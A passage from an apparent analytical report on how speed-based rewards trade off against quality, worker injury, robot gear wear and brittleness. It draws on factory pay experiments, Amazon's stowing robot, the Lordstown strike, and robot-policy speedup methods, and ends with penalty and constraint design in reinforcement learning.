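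Neither reward's damage terms cover harm to a person the robot falls on. The policy from Meng and colleagues lands on its torso and thighs because the reward penalizes impacts there less, and it would land the same way on a child. People may also run robots faster because they are better protected, which would cancel out the protection. Meng and colleagues list being able to run more aggressive experiments as a benefit of their method.

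### How a shorter cycle wears out a gear

Much wear involves no fall or impact. By a common engineering rule, the life of a robot's gearbox, counted in cycles, falls with the cube of the torque it carries:

new life ÷ old life = (old torque ÷ new torque)³

If nearly all the torque goes into starting and stopping the arm, shortening the cycle by 20 per cent multiplies the torque by 1/0.8², or 1.56. The life then falls to (1/1.56)³, or about 26 per cent, of its original length.

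Suppose the packing arm's gearbox would last five years at the careful 40-second cycle. An engineer then speeds up every movement to cut the cycle to 32 seconds. The gearbox now lasts 26 per cent as many cycles and gets through them 25 per cent faster, so it fails after just over a year. During the first months, the only visible change is a rise in output from 90 cartons an hour to 112.

The faster cycle might still be a good decision. If the arm runs 4,000 hours a year, the gearbox lasts for 1.8 million cartons at the original speed and about 472,000 at the faster one. If a replacement costs $3,600, including lost production, the cost of wear rises from 0.2 cents a carton to about 0.8 cents. An owner who earns a few cents on each carton would accept that. But if the reward has no term for wear, training would produce the faster cycle however much a gearbox costs.

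The 26 per cent figure is close to a worst case, because some of the torque in a real arm just holds the arm up and doesn't change with speed. If this holding torque is half of the original torque, and it simply adds to the torque that moves the arm, the total torque rises by 28 per cent and the gearbox keeps about 48 per cent of its life.

The loss also depends on where the saved time comes from. Removing a pause between movements doesn't change the torque, and neither does shortening the path by the right amount. If the engineer moves the mugs and the carton so that the arm travels 36 per cent less far, the arm can finish 20 per cent sooner with the same acceleration. This is Gilbreth's kind of improvement, and it adds no gearbox wear per cycle. The arm also moves 20 per cent slower at each point of its path, so it hits people less hard.

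Many robot rewards penalize squared torque, which should discourage wear, but the penalty grows more slowly than wear as the robot speeds up. When the cycle gets 20 per cent shorter, squared torque rises by a factor of 2.44, and the penalty applies for 20 per cent fewer steps. The penalty per cycle therefore roughly doubles, while the wear per cycle almost quadruples. A weight that matches wear at the old speed would be about half of what it should be at the new one.

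### Gears and tendons

Strain injuries in workers resemble gear wear in some ways. Both build up over many cycles that each seem harmless. Working faster raises output at once, but the damage appears much later. The risk score in the poultry plants depends on force and repetition together, as does the life of a gear.

The main difference is that human tissue repairs itself, while a robot's metal body can't, as Shi and colleagues note. A ten-second pause between shelving pods gives a picker's shoulder time to recover, but a gear wears with each cycle, so the same pause only delays its failure. An allowance for rest can therefore prevent some of the damage to a worker, but a robot needs gentler acceleration, a shorter path or a stronger gear.

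An engineer can restore a robot arm to full speed by fitting a new gearbox, but the Amazon picker in Pennsylvania could not replace his injured shoulder. The company that chose the faster cycle pays for the gearbox. When a worker like him leaves, the employer pays to hire and train someone else, but the worker still bears much of the cost of the injury.

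## Does rewarding speed lower quality?

Rewarding speed can lower the quality of the product, injure workers and wear out robots. The multitask model predicts lower quality when careful work takes time and the employer can't measure it. Field studies of pay by output mostly support this prediction, but quality seems to hold up where the employer can trace faults and charge workers for them. Data from a warehouse robot at Amazon suggest that the same two conditions matter for machines.

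### Secret inspectors in Chinese factories

To test the model, researchers need to see faults that the employer doesn't see, without the workers knowing. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, did this at five firms in Fujian, China, by hiring secret inspectors. The 126 workers packed clocks, alarms and attachments for GPS devices, or assembled small clock parts. The firms counted each worker's output but checked at most 5 per cent of it for quality and didn't record who had made a faulty piece. The secret inspectors checked every piece and knew who had made it.

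Each trial lasted about three days. On the first day, people worked as usual. On the second, half of them received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target that averaged 24 per cent above normal output. The other half received a letter that only thanked them for their hard work. The groups swapped on the third day. The bonus came to about 40 per cent of base pay.

Some of the firms normally paid a fixed hourly wage, and others paid by the piece. In the table, the defect rate is the share of possible mistakes that the workers made.

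| Normal pay | Measure | Usual conditions | Thank-you letter | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | Defect rate | 1.90% | 2.37% | 3.16% |
| Fixed wage | Hours in which a worker met the target | 7.9% | 51.1% | 87.1% |
| Piece rate | Defect rate | 0.13% | 0.12% | 0.13% |
| Piece rate | Hours in which a worker met the target | 14.6% | 23.2% | 30.5% |

Among the fixed-wage workers, the bonus raised output by about a third compared with the letter alone, and the defect rate also rose by about a third. The piece-rate workers produced only about 4 per cent more, and their defect rate barely changed. In the version published three years later (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018), quality likewise fell by a statistically significant amount only among fixed-wage workers.

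The averages in the table are a safer guide to the size of the effect than the 97 per cent rise that Hong and colleagues report in the fixed-wage workers' defect rate. They calculated that figure using logarithms of the hourly defect rates. About a quarter of the hourly records contained no defects, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added a tiny number to every rate. This makes the difference between an hour with no defects and an hour with one look very large.

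Even so, the bonus may have been worthwhile. Suppose each unit offers one chance to make a mistake. An employer who used to get 100 units, with 2.4 of them faulty, now gets 134, with 4.2 faulty. That is about 32 more good units and just under 2 more faulty ones, which works out to 17 good units for every extra fault. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, the employer loses only if a fault costs more than 17 good units are worth. At the alarm factory, where each worker plugged in a circuit and folded the instruction sheet, a loose circuit might cost that much, but a badly folded sheet wouldn't.

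Hong and colleagues suggest that the piece-rate workers were already close to their fastest pace, so the bonus gave them little reason to change anything. This doesn't show that piece rates are harmless, because any loss of quality they caused would have happened before the experiment began. The researchers also didn't assign workers to piece rates. The piece-rate workers did different jobs in different factories, and those jobs may offer fewer chances for mistakes.

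The thank-you letter raised the fixed-wage workers' output by about 23 per cent without any money, which suggests that they could have been working harder before. It is unclear whether the letter also lowered quality. The average defect rate went up, but comparing each worker with their own earlier record shows no increase.

Two of the researchers had earlier tried an output bonus in one of the same factories, on tasks whose quality the managers could see, and found no loss of quality. Hong and colleagues also cite an experiment that paid economists for reviewing journal articles on time. The quality of their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, didn't change, but their anonymous reports to the articles' authors became slightly shorter. So people seem to keep up the quality of work that others can trace to them, even when their pay doesn't depend on it.

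### Windscreens that break at the installer's expense

Safelite Glass, the largest installer of car windscreens in the United States, went further and made workers pay for their faults. During 1994 and 1995 it moved its installers from hourly wages to piece rates of about $20 for each piece of glass, with a guaranteed minimum of about $11 an hour. In *Performance Pay and Productivity*, Lazear (1996) used the company's computer records to follow 3,707 installers over 19 months.

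Output per installer rose by 36 per cent. Individual installers raised their own output by 20 per cent, and much of the rest came from a change in the workforce, as the most productive installers became less likely to leave. The 36 per cent is a difference in logarithms, equivalent to an ordinary increase of about 43 per cent, which is close to the 44 per cent in the published version (Lazear, 2000).

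Most bad installations at Safelite soon showed up as broken windscreens, and the company could easily identify who had fitted them. That installer had to fit a replacement unpaid, and pay for the glass, before getting any more paid jobs. Under a second system, a randomly chosen installer from the same shop did the repair unpaid. The installers knew whose mistake they were fixing, and they pressed colleagues who made too many mistakes to improve or resign.

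The first rule makes careless work unprofitable unless it rarely breaks glass. On piece rates, the average installer fitted 3.2 pieces of glass in an eight-hour day, or one every two and a half hours. Suppose an installer can save 15 minutes by skimping, and replacement glass costs $100. At $20 per job, 15 minutes are worth $2. Without the rule, the installer would gain that $2 every time, however many windscreens broke. With the rule, each broken windscreen costs the installer $120, for the glass and the time spent on an unpaid job, so skimping is profitable only if it breaks fewer than one extra windscreen in 60.

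Lazear describes how Safelite protected quality, but the 1996 version of his paper gives no defect rates. Economists have since cited Safelite as a case where measured quality held up under piece rates. Safelite's method depends on faults that appear quickly and are easy to trace to the installer. It would do little about a seal that starts to leak five years later, when the installer may have left and the owner may have sold the car.

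Rewarding speed can also lower one kind of quality without lowering another. In *The High Quality of Piece Rate*, Silverman and Perekoppi compare technicians on piece rates with technicians on hourly wages at a large home-services company. The piece-rate technicians finished jobs faster and had similar defect rates, but their customers were less satisfied. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so pay might not explain the whole gap. But the multitask model predicts this pattern if a defect leads to a repair visit and a rushed conversation has no consequence for the technician.

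Checking work costs money. When an American shoe manufacturer switched from piece rates to hourly pay, productivity fell but profits rose, partly because the company spent less on monitoring and on insurance for injured workers (Freeman and Kleiner, 1998, *The Last American Shoe Manufacturers*).

### A robot that fills fabric shelves

Stowing is Amazon's term for putting an item into a pod, from which a picker can later take it. Amazon's workers do this more than 14 billion times a year. Each side of a pod is a set of fabric bins with elastic bands across the front, which stop items falling out while wheeled robots carry the pod.

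*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that does this job in one of Amazon's warehouses. One arm pulls the bands aside. Another holds the item between two paddles fitted with small conveyor belts, which roll it into the bin. This second arm also has a thin aluminium plank for pushing aside items already in the bin.

In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, while people working on the same floor stowed 243. Hudson and colleagues don't report how many items the people dropped or damaged, so this comparison covers only speed. For the robots, people reviewed the outcomes of 100,000 attempts:

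| Outcome | Share of attempts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 85.86% | The item went into the right place undamaged |
| Safe failure | 9.31% | The robot kept hold of the item and sent it back for another try |
| Drop | 3.77% | The item, or one already in the bin, fell on the floor |
| Other defect | 0.82% | For example, an item stuck out of the bin |
| Damage | 0.24% | The robot damaged the item or one already in the bin |

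The last three rows are the defects, and together they make up 4.83 per cent of attempts.

Before each attempt, the software chooses from up to 32 waiting items, up to 52 bins and several ways of placing an item. It looks for the combination that most increases the expected number of items stowed per hour:

expected rate = p × (N + 1)/(T + t₁) + (1 − p) × N/(T + t₀)

N is the number of items stowed so far and T is the time this has taken. The attempt succeeds with probability p, taking t₁ if it succeeds and t₀ if it fails.

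During the 100,000 attempts, the robots used a simpler version instead of calculating this formula. They tried the most reliable kinds of placement first and put the largest item into the smallest gap that would hold it. A newer version learns to predict p, t₁ and t₀ from past attempts. In a trial at one robot station, it raised the average rate from 308 to 326 items an hour. Hudson and colleagues report this gain in speed but not whether the number of defects changed.

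A safe failure, in which the robot keeps hold of the item, and a defect, such as a drop or a torn book, both leave N unchanged, so they differ in the formula only by how long they take. Suppose the robot has stowed 200 items in 3,000 seconds, which is 240 an hour. In the simplest kind of placement, a success takes 10.87 seconds on average and would raise the rate to 240.3. A defect takes 10.17 seconds and would lower it to 239.2, while a safe failure takes 18.24 seconds and would lower it to 238.5, so by this measure dropping the item is better than keeping hold of it.

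Most of the safeguards are therefore outside the formula. Fixed rules exclude some choices, such as putting heavy items high up. Sensors can stop an insertion that is going wrong, and the belts then pull the item back. The plank also keeps the new item from rubbing against its neighbours, and Hudson and colleagues largely credit this for the low rate of damage.

### When a drop is cheaper than a safe failure

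Simple placements, in which the robot uses free space without moving anything, account for about 80,000 of the attempts. They show how much speed the robot gives up by being careful:

| Outcome | Attempts | Average time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72,390 | 10.87 s | 218.6 hours |
| Safe failure | 4,530 | 18.24 s | 23.0 hours |
| Defect | 2,875 | 10.17 s | 8.1 hours |

Cycles that end in a defect are short because the robot often hasn't detected the error and starts the next cycle. Safe failures take longer because the robot has to return the item before it can continue.

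The robot stowed 72,390 items in 249.65 hours of simple placements, or 290 an hour. This rate is higher than the 224 an hour in the warehouse figures partly because it leaves out harder placements and the time to change pods.

The published averages allow a hypothetical calculation for a robot that never backs out, so that every safe failure becomes a defect. Nothing in the paper suggests that Amazon's robot behaves this way. Each of these 4,530 attempts would take 8.07 seconds less, saving about ten hours in total. The robot would stow the same number of items in 239.50 hours, or 302 an hour. Its measured rate would rise by 4 per cent, while its defects would rise from 2,875 to 7,405, or 2.6 times as many.

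A designer can remove this incentive by subtracting a price for each defect, counted in stowed items. If the price is x, the careful robot and the hasty one score equally when

(72,390 − 2,875x)/249.65 = (72,390 − 7,405x)/239.50

This gives x = 0.63. With any higher penalty, the careful robot scores better. The actual loss from a drop is probably well above 0.63. If a person needs one minute to pick up the item and return it to the system, they could have stowed four items in that time.

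In the Chinese factories, each extra fault came with about 17 extra good units. Here, the robot would gain less than two-thirds of an item for each extra defect, which is a terrible trade for Amazon. The robot would still score higher under a rule that counts only items per hour.

Some trades of quality for speed are harder to prevent. On 4.8 per cent of stows, the elastic bands still overlap the opening when the robot is ready to insert the item, and the robot currently goes ahead even if it detects this. Hudson and colleagues attribute 19 per cent of all drops to these cases, which means that about 15 per cent of these attempts end in a drop, compared with about 3 per cent of others.

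Going ahead makes sense if only the rate matters. The robot has already spent most of the cycle fetching the item and moving it to the bin. The insertion takes another 1 to 4 seconds and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. At 224 items an hour, the robot handles about a quarter of an item in 4 seconds, so going ahead gains at least 0.35 of an item on average. With a 15 per cent chance of a drop, backing out is better only if the penalty for a drop is more than about 2.3 items, or higher still if backing out also takes time. A penalty of one item per defect would therefore stop the imaginary hasty robot but wouldn't stop this one from going ahead. Hudson and colleagues say the behaviour has to change as Amazon deploys more robots, and they are developing a model to decide when to abort.

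The penalty for a defect would also affect how often the robot uses its plank to push other items aside. Pushing items aside lets the robot fit more into each pod, so it waits less often for a new one, which takes about six seconds to arrive. But 9.7 per cent of these attempts end in a defect, compared with 3.6 per cent of simple placements. Attempts that use the plank make up a fifth of all attempts and two-fifths of the defects. A higher penalty would favour leaving the pod less full.

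### Which defects the robot can detect

The system can only subtract a penalty for defects it detects. During an attempt, the robot relies mainly on touch. If the conveyor belts stall or the gripper stays as wide as the item, the item hasn't gone in. These checks work less well for soft or very thin items. In one case, a soft toy in a plastic bag caught on the edge of a bin, bent downwards and slid off, and the robot couldn't detect the problem by touch.

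Item tracking automatically labels drops. The label comes too late to save the item, but it would be enough to penalize the drop and train the robot to avoid similar attempts. Drops are 78 per cent of all defects. Hudson and colleagues relied on human annotators to identify the rest, which are damage and the mixed group of other defects.

Penalising drops alone would give the robot no direct incentive to avoid the defects that only people can recognise, and might make some of them more common. If the robot could prevent drops by gripping harder or pushing items further in, the recorded defects would fall while more boxes were crushed and more books bent.

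Damage is the rarest kind of defect, but Hudson and colleagues say the system is commercially viable only if damage stays very low. More than a quarter of it happens when an item hits the floor, so roughly one drop in 60 causes damage. At that rate, the imaginary hasty robot would damage about 70 more items. Another 14 per cent is to books during insertion, when a neighbouring item can catch the pages and fold them back. A further 10 per cent is to light boxes crushed in the gripper, which squeezes every item with 80 newtons, about the weight of 8 kilograms. Gripping light items less firmly would probably prevent most of the crushing.

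Some defects cause trouble only after the pod has left, so they wouldn't lower the rate at the station where the robot made the mistake. An item that sticks out of its bin, or a band that hasn't closed properly, may do no harm until the pod moves. The robot also rarely stacks items, because a stacked item can slip out between the bands on the way.

How the robot arranges a bin also affects the picker's work. Amazon wants every item to be visible from the front and book titles to face outwards, so that pickers can find things quickly. A robot that hid small items behind large ones might stow faster, but it would lower the picker's rate. Amazon deals with this through fixed placement rules.

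Damage that nobody notices in the warehouse is harder to penalize. Safelite could trace a broken windscreen to one installer, but warehouse damage is hard to trace because people and robots keep adding items to the same bins and taking them out. When a customer receives a book with bent pages, the robot may have bent them while inserting it, or someone may have bent them days later while reaching for something else.

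## Why does work tuned for speed break down when conditions change?

Most of the drawbacks described so far grow steadily with speed. But sometimes a job runs well at high speed until a small disturbance causes output to collapse. This is called brittleness, and it often comes from removing slack, the spare time, space, force or stock that lets work continue after a disturbance. The humanoid that learned to lean forward walked faster in simulation, but the lean left it too little margin of balance on a real floor.

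Suppose a car reaches each worker on an assembly line every 36 seconds, and one worker's job takes 33. A bolt sticks on one car in twelve, adding 15 seconds. With 3 seconds to spare on each car, the worker catches up after five cars. Then a manager notices the idle time and adds a 2-second task. With only 1 second to spare, the worker would need fifteen cars to catch up, but the next bolt sticks after twelve, leaving the worker 3 seconds further behind each time.

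The worker falls behind and has to let about six of the 800 cars in a shift go by unfinished. The manager added only 6 per cent to each job, and each worker still finishes more than 99 per cent of the cars. But if 100 workers along the line are in the same position and their misses fall at random, about half the cars will leave with something missing. The allowance for unavoidable delay covers problems such as sticking bolts, but an analyst who times a few smooth cycles sees it only as idle time.

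### Working to rule

Output can also depend on effort that the written method leaves out. In a work-to-rule dispute, output falls because workers follow the written rules exactly and do nothing extra.

In the packing job, the written method covers folding, placing, stuffing and taping. Suppose one carton in twenty has a torn flap. A worker who spends five extra seconds taping it still packs about 79 cartons an hour. If workers must instead report damaged cartons and wait four minutes for a supervisor, the average carton takes 12 seconds longer and output falls to 63 an hour. Workers could reach the target only because they made a repair that the method didn't mention.

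In other disputes, the rules require more caution than the normal pace allows. In 1968, American air traffic controllers protested by keeping aircraft as far apart as the rulebook required, which caused long delays. They had normally kept traffic moving by letting aircraft fly closer together than that. The Amazon workers faced the same conflict when they couldn't lift as the safety videos taught and still reach their rate. So we can't tell from a fall in output under work-to-rule whether workers had been supplying skill or skipping precautions.

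A robot can't make up for gaps in its instructions this way unless its training prepared it to. If no demonstration or simulated episode included a torn flap, the packing arm may tape the carton badly or stop.

### What happened at Lordstown

A well-known case of a fast line breaking down is General Motors' plant at Lordstown, Ohio, which built the Vega, a small car, from 1970. According to the Reuther Library's *The 1972 Lordstown Strike*, GM expected the plant to build 100 cars an hour when most plants made about 55. In October 1971 a tougher management team, the General Motors Assembly Division, took over, cut jobs and gave the remaining workers extra tasks.

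According to the Reuther Library, after the cuts each worker had 36 seconds per job instead of the standard 60. But that figure is an hour divided by 100 cars, so it doesn't depend on how many people work on the line. Time's *Labor Sabotage at Lordstown*, written during the dispute, dates the trouble to mid-1971, about a year after the automated line started up. The change then was in how much each person had to do in the 36 seconds. In The New York Review of Books, the local union president describes the company adding one task to a worker's job: "On paper it looks like he's got time," but one more thing "can kill you." As in the meat plants, line speed alone is a poor guide to the load on each worker.

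The line delivered its 100 cars an hour, but many were unfinished or damaged. Time reports that the repair lot held 2,000 cars, or 20 hours of production at full speed. When it filled up, GM stopped the line and sent the workers home without pay. By early 1972, according to The New York Review of Books, the plant was running at half its weekly capacity, equivalent to about 50 cars an hour, which was fewer than an ordinary line made.

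Workers filed 5,000 grievances, and in February 97 per cent of those voting authorised a strike. The strike took place in March and lasted about three weeks. The Reuther Library cites a New York Times estimate of $150 million in lost sales and says the settlement essentially restored the conditions that existed before the new managers arrived.

The cause of the defects is less certain. GM blamed sabotage, and the union admitted to very few cases. Time lists slit upholstery, cut ignition wires and keys broken off in trunk locks, which are hard to explain by haste. It also lists loose and missing bolts, which haste easily explains. Machines caused some of the faults. The New York Review of Books describes automatic spray guns that painted car windows, and a computer error that gave one car the wrong front springs. None of these sources gives the number of defects from each cause.

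Herman (2009) says many workers let cars pass without doing their jobs. His history, *In the heart of the heart of the country*, sides with the workers against both GM and the union, but it also quotes the local president as saying that the members had decided "to work at their old pace". This resembles working to rule, so the collapse doesn't prove that the work was physically impossible, though a production plan that fails when workers refuse extra tasks is still brittle.

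Later retellings have added errors. LaborPress quotes a retired union official who puts the line speed at 101 cars "per minute", or one every 0.6 seconds, but he must have meant per hour. A savings estimate from the time of the dispute is also doubtful. The New York Review of Books says GM would save $1 million a year if each worker worked another half second an hour, and Herman gives $2 million for a full second. Time reports pay and benefits of $7 an hour. At that rate, with 8,000 workers each working 2,000 hours a year, half a second an hour is worth only about $16,000 a year. Half a second a minute would be worth about $930,000, so someone may have confused hours with minutes.

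The strike also became a symbol of a generation. Bunk cites the historian Erik Loomis, who explains it as a sign of unrest among younger workers. The plant's workers were about 24 on average, and many hated the monotony. But Time's reporter found that they wanted more time, in effect slack, to do their single, simple job. Some union leaders dismissed "job enrichment", which meant giving each worker more tasks, as a con.

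### Why a policy fails when it runs faster

Policies copy the slow pace of human demonstrations. Engineers can overcome this by running the policies at a higher speed, which is called faster-than-demonstration execution. *SAIL* (Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is harder than playing a video at double speed.

A policy usually outputs target positions, and a separate controller drives the motors towards them. The arm always lags behind its target. If the lag is a tenth of a second, an arm moving at 20 centimetres a second is 2 centimetres behind, and at triple speed it is 6 centimetres behind. This tracking error can make the gripper miss. It also puts the arm in positions that no demonstration contained, where the policy's next prediction is less reliable, so errors compound.

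Sensing delays add to the problem because a faster arm travels further before it can react. In *VOLT* (Ramirez Sanchez, Evans and colleagues, 2026), the policy takes about 0.1 seconds to turn camera images into its next 32 actions. When the researchers trained a robot on demonstrations run at four times their original speed throughout, it often missed a cup, and its gripper was already far away by the time it began to correct the error.

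The delay also limits how fast the robot can run, because the robot has to pause if it runs out of planned actions before it has computed new ones. Suppose a policy plans 32 steps ahead, needs 8 of them to join one plan smoothly to the next, and takes 0.3 seconds to compute a new plan. The other 24 steps must last at least 0.3 seconds, or 12.5 milliseconds each. If the demonstrations were recorded at 50 milliseconds a step, the robot can't go more than four times as fast as the demonstrations without pausing.

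Finally, objects behave differently at higher speeds. In one of Arachchige and colleagues' simulations, a robot moving a can quickly sometimes threw it out of the workspace. Yuan and colleagues had a robot catch the tag of a swinging tea bag. The timing of the swing depends mainly on the length of the string, so a faster arm arrives at the wrong moment unless the policy changes its timing. Their speed policy ran this part at twice the original pace and the final throw into the bin at four times the original pace.

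SAIL, the system that Arachchige and colleagues built, addresses the first two problems more than the third. It uses a stiffer controller that follows targets closely, and trains the policy on the positions the arm actually reached instead of those the operator commanded. It slows down for complex motions or when the gripper opens or closes, and it keeps executing the previous plan while computing the next. On real robots, Arachchige and colleagues compared it with a policy that they simply ran faster, in ten trials per task:

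| Task | Success, simply faster | Success, SAIL | SAIL's speed relative to demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cups | 10% | 40% | 1.8× |
| Folding a shirt | 10% | 30% | 2.2× |
| Packing chicken | 40% | 90% | 2.3× |
| Serving with two arms | 40% | 70% | 2.4× |
| Putting a bowl in an oven | 90% | 100% | 2.5× |
| Plating fruit | 60% | 80% | 2.7× |
| Wiping a board | 90% | 70% | 3.3× |

The failures included picking up two cups at once, knocking over other cups, missing a shirt collar and dropping fruit during a jerky movement. Both systems aimed for five times the original speed, but neither came close. The table has no normal-speed policy, so it can't show how much speeding up reduced either method's success.

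Wiping is the exception, and Arachchige and colleagues suspect that the stiff controller couldn't adjust to steady contact with the board at high speed. In a separate simulation, random errors in the targets also reduced success more with a stiff controller than with a loose one. A loose controller has some slack in the force it applies. Removing that slack makes the arm more accurate when the targets are good but more likely to fail when they aren't.

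In simulation, SAIL ran up to four times as fast as the demonstrations, but Arachchige and colleagues had removed the simulated arm's torque limits so that they wouldn't restrict its speed. On a precise task called Square, running the policy faster cut success from 83 to 55 per cent. SAIL avoided that drop, succeeding 86 per cent of the time, by running at only 1.2 times the original speed.

### Speeding up only some of the motion

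The 2026 methods mostly try to find the parts of a task where slack is unnecessary. SAIL treats a long straight movement as easy, which fails when the robot is carrying a tower of loose blocks, because the tower falls over if the arm moves too fast. VOLT instead runs the whole demonstration through a model that processes images and text, which marks the parts that need care. It correctly marked the carrying phase as slow.

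In tests by Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, VOLT's policies were up to 2.57 times as fast as normal ones and succeeded about as often. The researchers then sped up the easy parts until the controller could no longer follow. Success fell by nearly 30 per cent on both tasks they tried, and completion time hardly improved because the robot had to redo what it got wrong.

Oh, Domae and Yagi (2026), in *EgoSpeedUp*, took the tempo from videos of people doing the same task by hand. They divided each recording into phases, such as approach and grasp, and compared how long the robot and the people took over each. They tested the method on straightening a rope and on moving a small tower of blocks, with 20 trials per task:

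| Policy | Rope: success | Rope: time | Blocks: success | Blocks: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pace | 60% | 14.8 s | 55% | 14.5 s |
| Everything at 4× | 55% | 5.9 s | 25% | 4.9 s |
| Human tempo | 80% | 5.6 s | 85% | 12.9 s |

People swing a rope quickly to straighten it, so in that task speed is part of a good method. They carry a tower slowly, and the robot learned to do the same. The robot doesn't copy their pace exactly, because Oh and colleagues compared phases by their number of recorded steps, at about 10 steps a second for the robot and 20 for the people. A phase therefore gets a speedup only if the robot took more than twice as long over it as the people did, and even then the robot's new pace is only about half theirs. The robot learns which phases people do relatively quickly, but its absolute speed depends partly on the recording rates.

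*Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* describes a method that learns how fast to move from people who move a handheld gripper directly, without a remote-controlled arm. It speeds up remote-controlled demonstrations by 1.57 times near grasps and releases but only 1.28 times in between, because remote operators hesitate most around objects. A rule that slows down near every grasp would do the opposite. With the new timing, the robot stacked three cups in 3.5 seconds instead of 6.0, and it succeeded in 29 of 30 trials with both the old and new timing. A policy trained only on the fastest quarter of the recordings succeeded in 9 of 30, though it also had far less data to learn from.

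In some tasks, the controller matters as much as the timing. A policy trained on the original handheld recordings folded a towel in 13 per cent of trials with a common controller that doesn't plan around the motors' limits, and in 97 per cent with one that slows down wherever the motion would otherwise exceed a limit.

A robot can also choose its speed as it works. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates the next movement at several speeds. One version picks the fastest movement that stays within preset bounds on how far the arm and hand move at each step. Another evaluates the options based on the state of the task and keeps the previous speed when its confidence is low. A robot that is already moving fast therefore stays fast in those moments, when slowing down would restore some slack.

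These results are promising, but the test conditions were fairly constant. Ramirez Sanchez, Oh and their colleagues varied where the objects started, but not how heavy or slippery they were. A policy that keeps its success rate in these tests may still have lost the slack it would need to handle a wet cup.

### What a failure costs

Even in constant conditions, a faster policy that fails more often may produce less. Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *RePace*, provide figures for working out when. Their method has a language model choose a speedup for each short stretch of a demonstration, up to a factor of 2, after comparing what each choice would remove from the training data. They tested it on a real arm that stacks cups, with 32 trials per policy:

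| Policy | Successes | Average time of successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Original pace | 23 of 32 (71.9%) | 41.6 s |
| Uniform speedup of 1.5× | 20 of 32 (62.5%) | 26.8 s |
| RePace | 22 of 32 (68.8%) | 21.4 s |

Suppose that failed attempts last as long as successful ones, and that after each failure a person spends R seconds picking up cups and putting them back. If an attempt takes T seconds and succeeds with probability p, the average time per success is

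T/p + R × (1 − p)/p

For the original policy, this is 57.9 seconds of robot time plus 0.39 resets. Uniform speedup needs 42.9 seconds and 0.60 resets. It saves 15 seconds per success but causes 0.21 more failures, so it stops paying once a reset takes more than about 72 seconds. RePace saves 26.8 seconds and causes only 0.063 more failures, so its break-even point is about 7 minutes. The number of successful stacks per hour changes as follows:

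| Time to reset after a failure | Original pace | Uniform speedup | RePace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 84 | 116 |
| 1 minute | 44 | 46 | 62 |
| 2 minutes | 34 | 31 | 42 |
| 10 minutes | 12.3 | 8.9 | 11.8 |

The break-even points are rough because there were so few trials. One more failure would lower RePace's break-even point from 7 minutes to about 3. If RePace had instead succeeded once more, it would have matched the original policy's success rate and been no worse than that policy, however long a reset took.

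The advantage of uniform speedup also depends on how long failed attempts last. A robot that has dropped a cup may keep trying until it reaches a time limit. If every failure lasted 60 seconds, uniform speedup would lose its advantage once a reset took more than about 11 seconds.

Uniform and selective speedup differ much as setting a pace differs from improving a method. Uniform speedup is like shortening the standard time for every element of a job, including those with no time to spare, while selective speedup shortens only the elements that have slack. Selective speedup still falls short of full motion study, because the robot follows much the same path. Removing an operator's hesitation comes closer, since it cuts part of the recording that contributed nothing to the task.

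Many papers report completion time for successful trials only, which hides the time lost to failures. A policy that fails on awkwardly placed objects can also look faster, because its average then covers only the easy cases. Oh and colleagues warn that their own speedup figure does not measure throughput.

For simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues therefore also calculate an effective speedup, which counts each failed trial as taking the full time limit. In a set of simulated kitchen tasks, RePace shortened successful trials by 31 per cent, but its effective speedup was only 1.5 per cent. On LIBERO, another set of simulated tasks, policies trained with VOLT finished their successful trials in 42 per cent fewer steps, but their success rate fell from 97 to 79 per cent, and they needed about 12 per cent more steps per success than the original policy. These results are much worse than those from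 VOLT's creators' own tests, perhaps partly because Lee and colleagues had to adapt VOLT to a different policy.

Throughput corrects for this, but, as with Amazon's stowing robot, a harmless failure and a damaging one lower it by the same amount if they take equally long. Throughput per robot also leaves out the work of the person doing the resets. With one-minute resets, the original policy and the uniformly faster one stack almost the same number of cups per hour, but the faster one needs 27 resets an hour instead of 17.

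If a company has plenty of robots but only one person to look after them, that person's time limits output. Someone who can do 60 resets an hour could support 153 successful stacks at the original pace, 132 with RePace and 100 with uniform speedup. Output then depends on the robots' success rate, not their speed, and the person spends the whole hour picking up cups.

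## Can penalties, limits or learned judges cover what the metric misses?

Suppose the packing arm works next to a person who stacks the cartons it has sealed. At a careful pace it seals 90 cartons an hour and crushes none. At a hasty pace it seals 100, crushes 4 of them, wears out its gearbox sooner and makes the person stack faster. The reward counts every sealed carton, crushed or not. Designers can make training respond to these three harms in several ways, which differ mainly in what the designers have to know beforehand.

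### Prices and thresholds

The designer has to choose how large a penalty should be. The hasty policy gains 10 cartons an hour and crushes 4 boxes, so the careful policy scores higher only if the penalty for each crushed box is more than 2.5 points. When there are several harms, their penalties also have to be the right size relative to each other. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, tried penalizing a simulated car more for a collision than for lesser offences. The car drove off the road, which carried a smaller penalty, instead of learning to avoid collisions. They ended up using the same penalty for every unsafe event.

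A constraint needs a threshold instead. Designers define a cost, a number kept separate from the reward that adds up the harm in an episode, and solve

maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d

where J_R is the expected reward per episode, J_C is the expected cost and d is the limit. For the packing arm, an episode could be one hour, the cost could be the number of crushed boxes, and d could be 1.

Many methods solve this with a Lagrangian, which moves the limit into the quantity that training maximises:

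L = J_R − λ × (J_C − d)

The policy learns to make L as large as possible. Meanwhile, the software adjusts the multiplier λ, which can't fall below zero:

new λ = old λ + step size × (J_C − d)

Training sets λ, the penalty per unit of harm, by raising it when the robot does more harm than the limit allows and lowering it when the robot does less.

Suppose λ starts at zero and the step size is 0.1. The hasty policy scores higher at first and crushes 3 boxes more than the limit, so λ rises by 0.3 a round. After nine rounds λ is 2.7, and the careful policy scores higher. That policy crushes 1 box fewer than the limit, so λ falls by 0.1 a round until the hasty policy scores higher again. After that, λ stays close to 2.5, and the hasty policy scores higher in about one round in four. On average the arm seals 92.5 cartons and crushes 1 box an hour. A real policy would change more gradually, but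 λ would work the same way.

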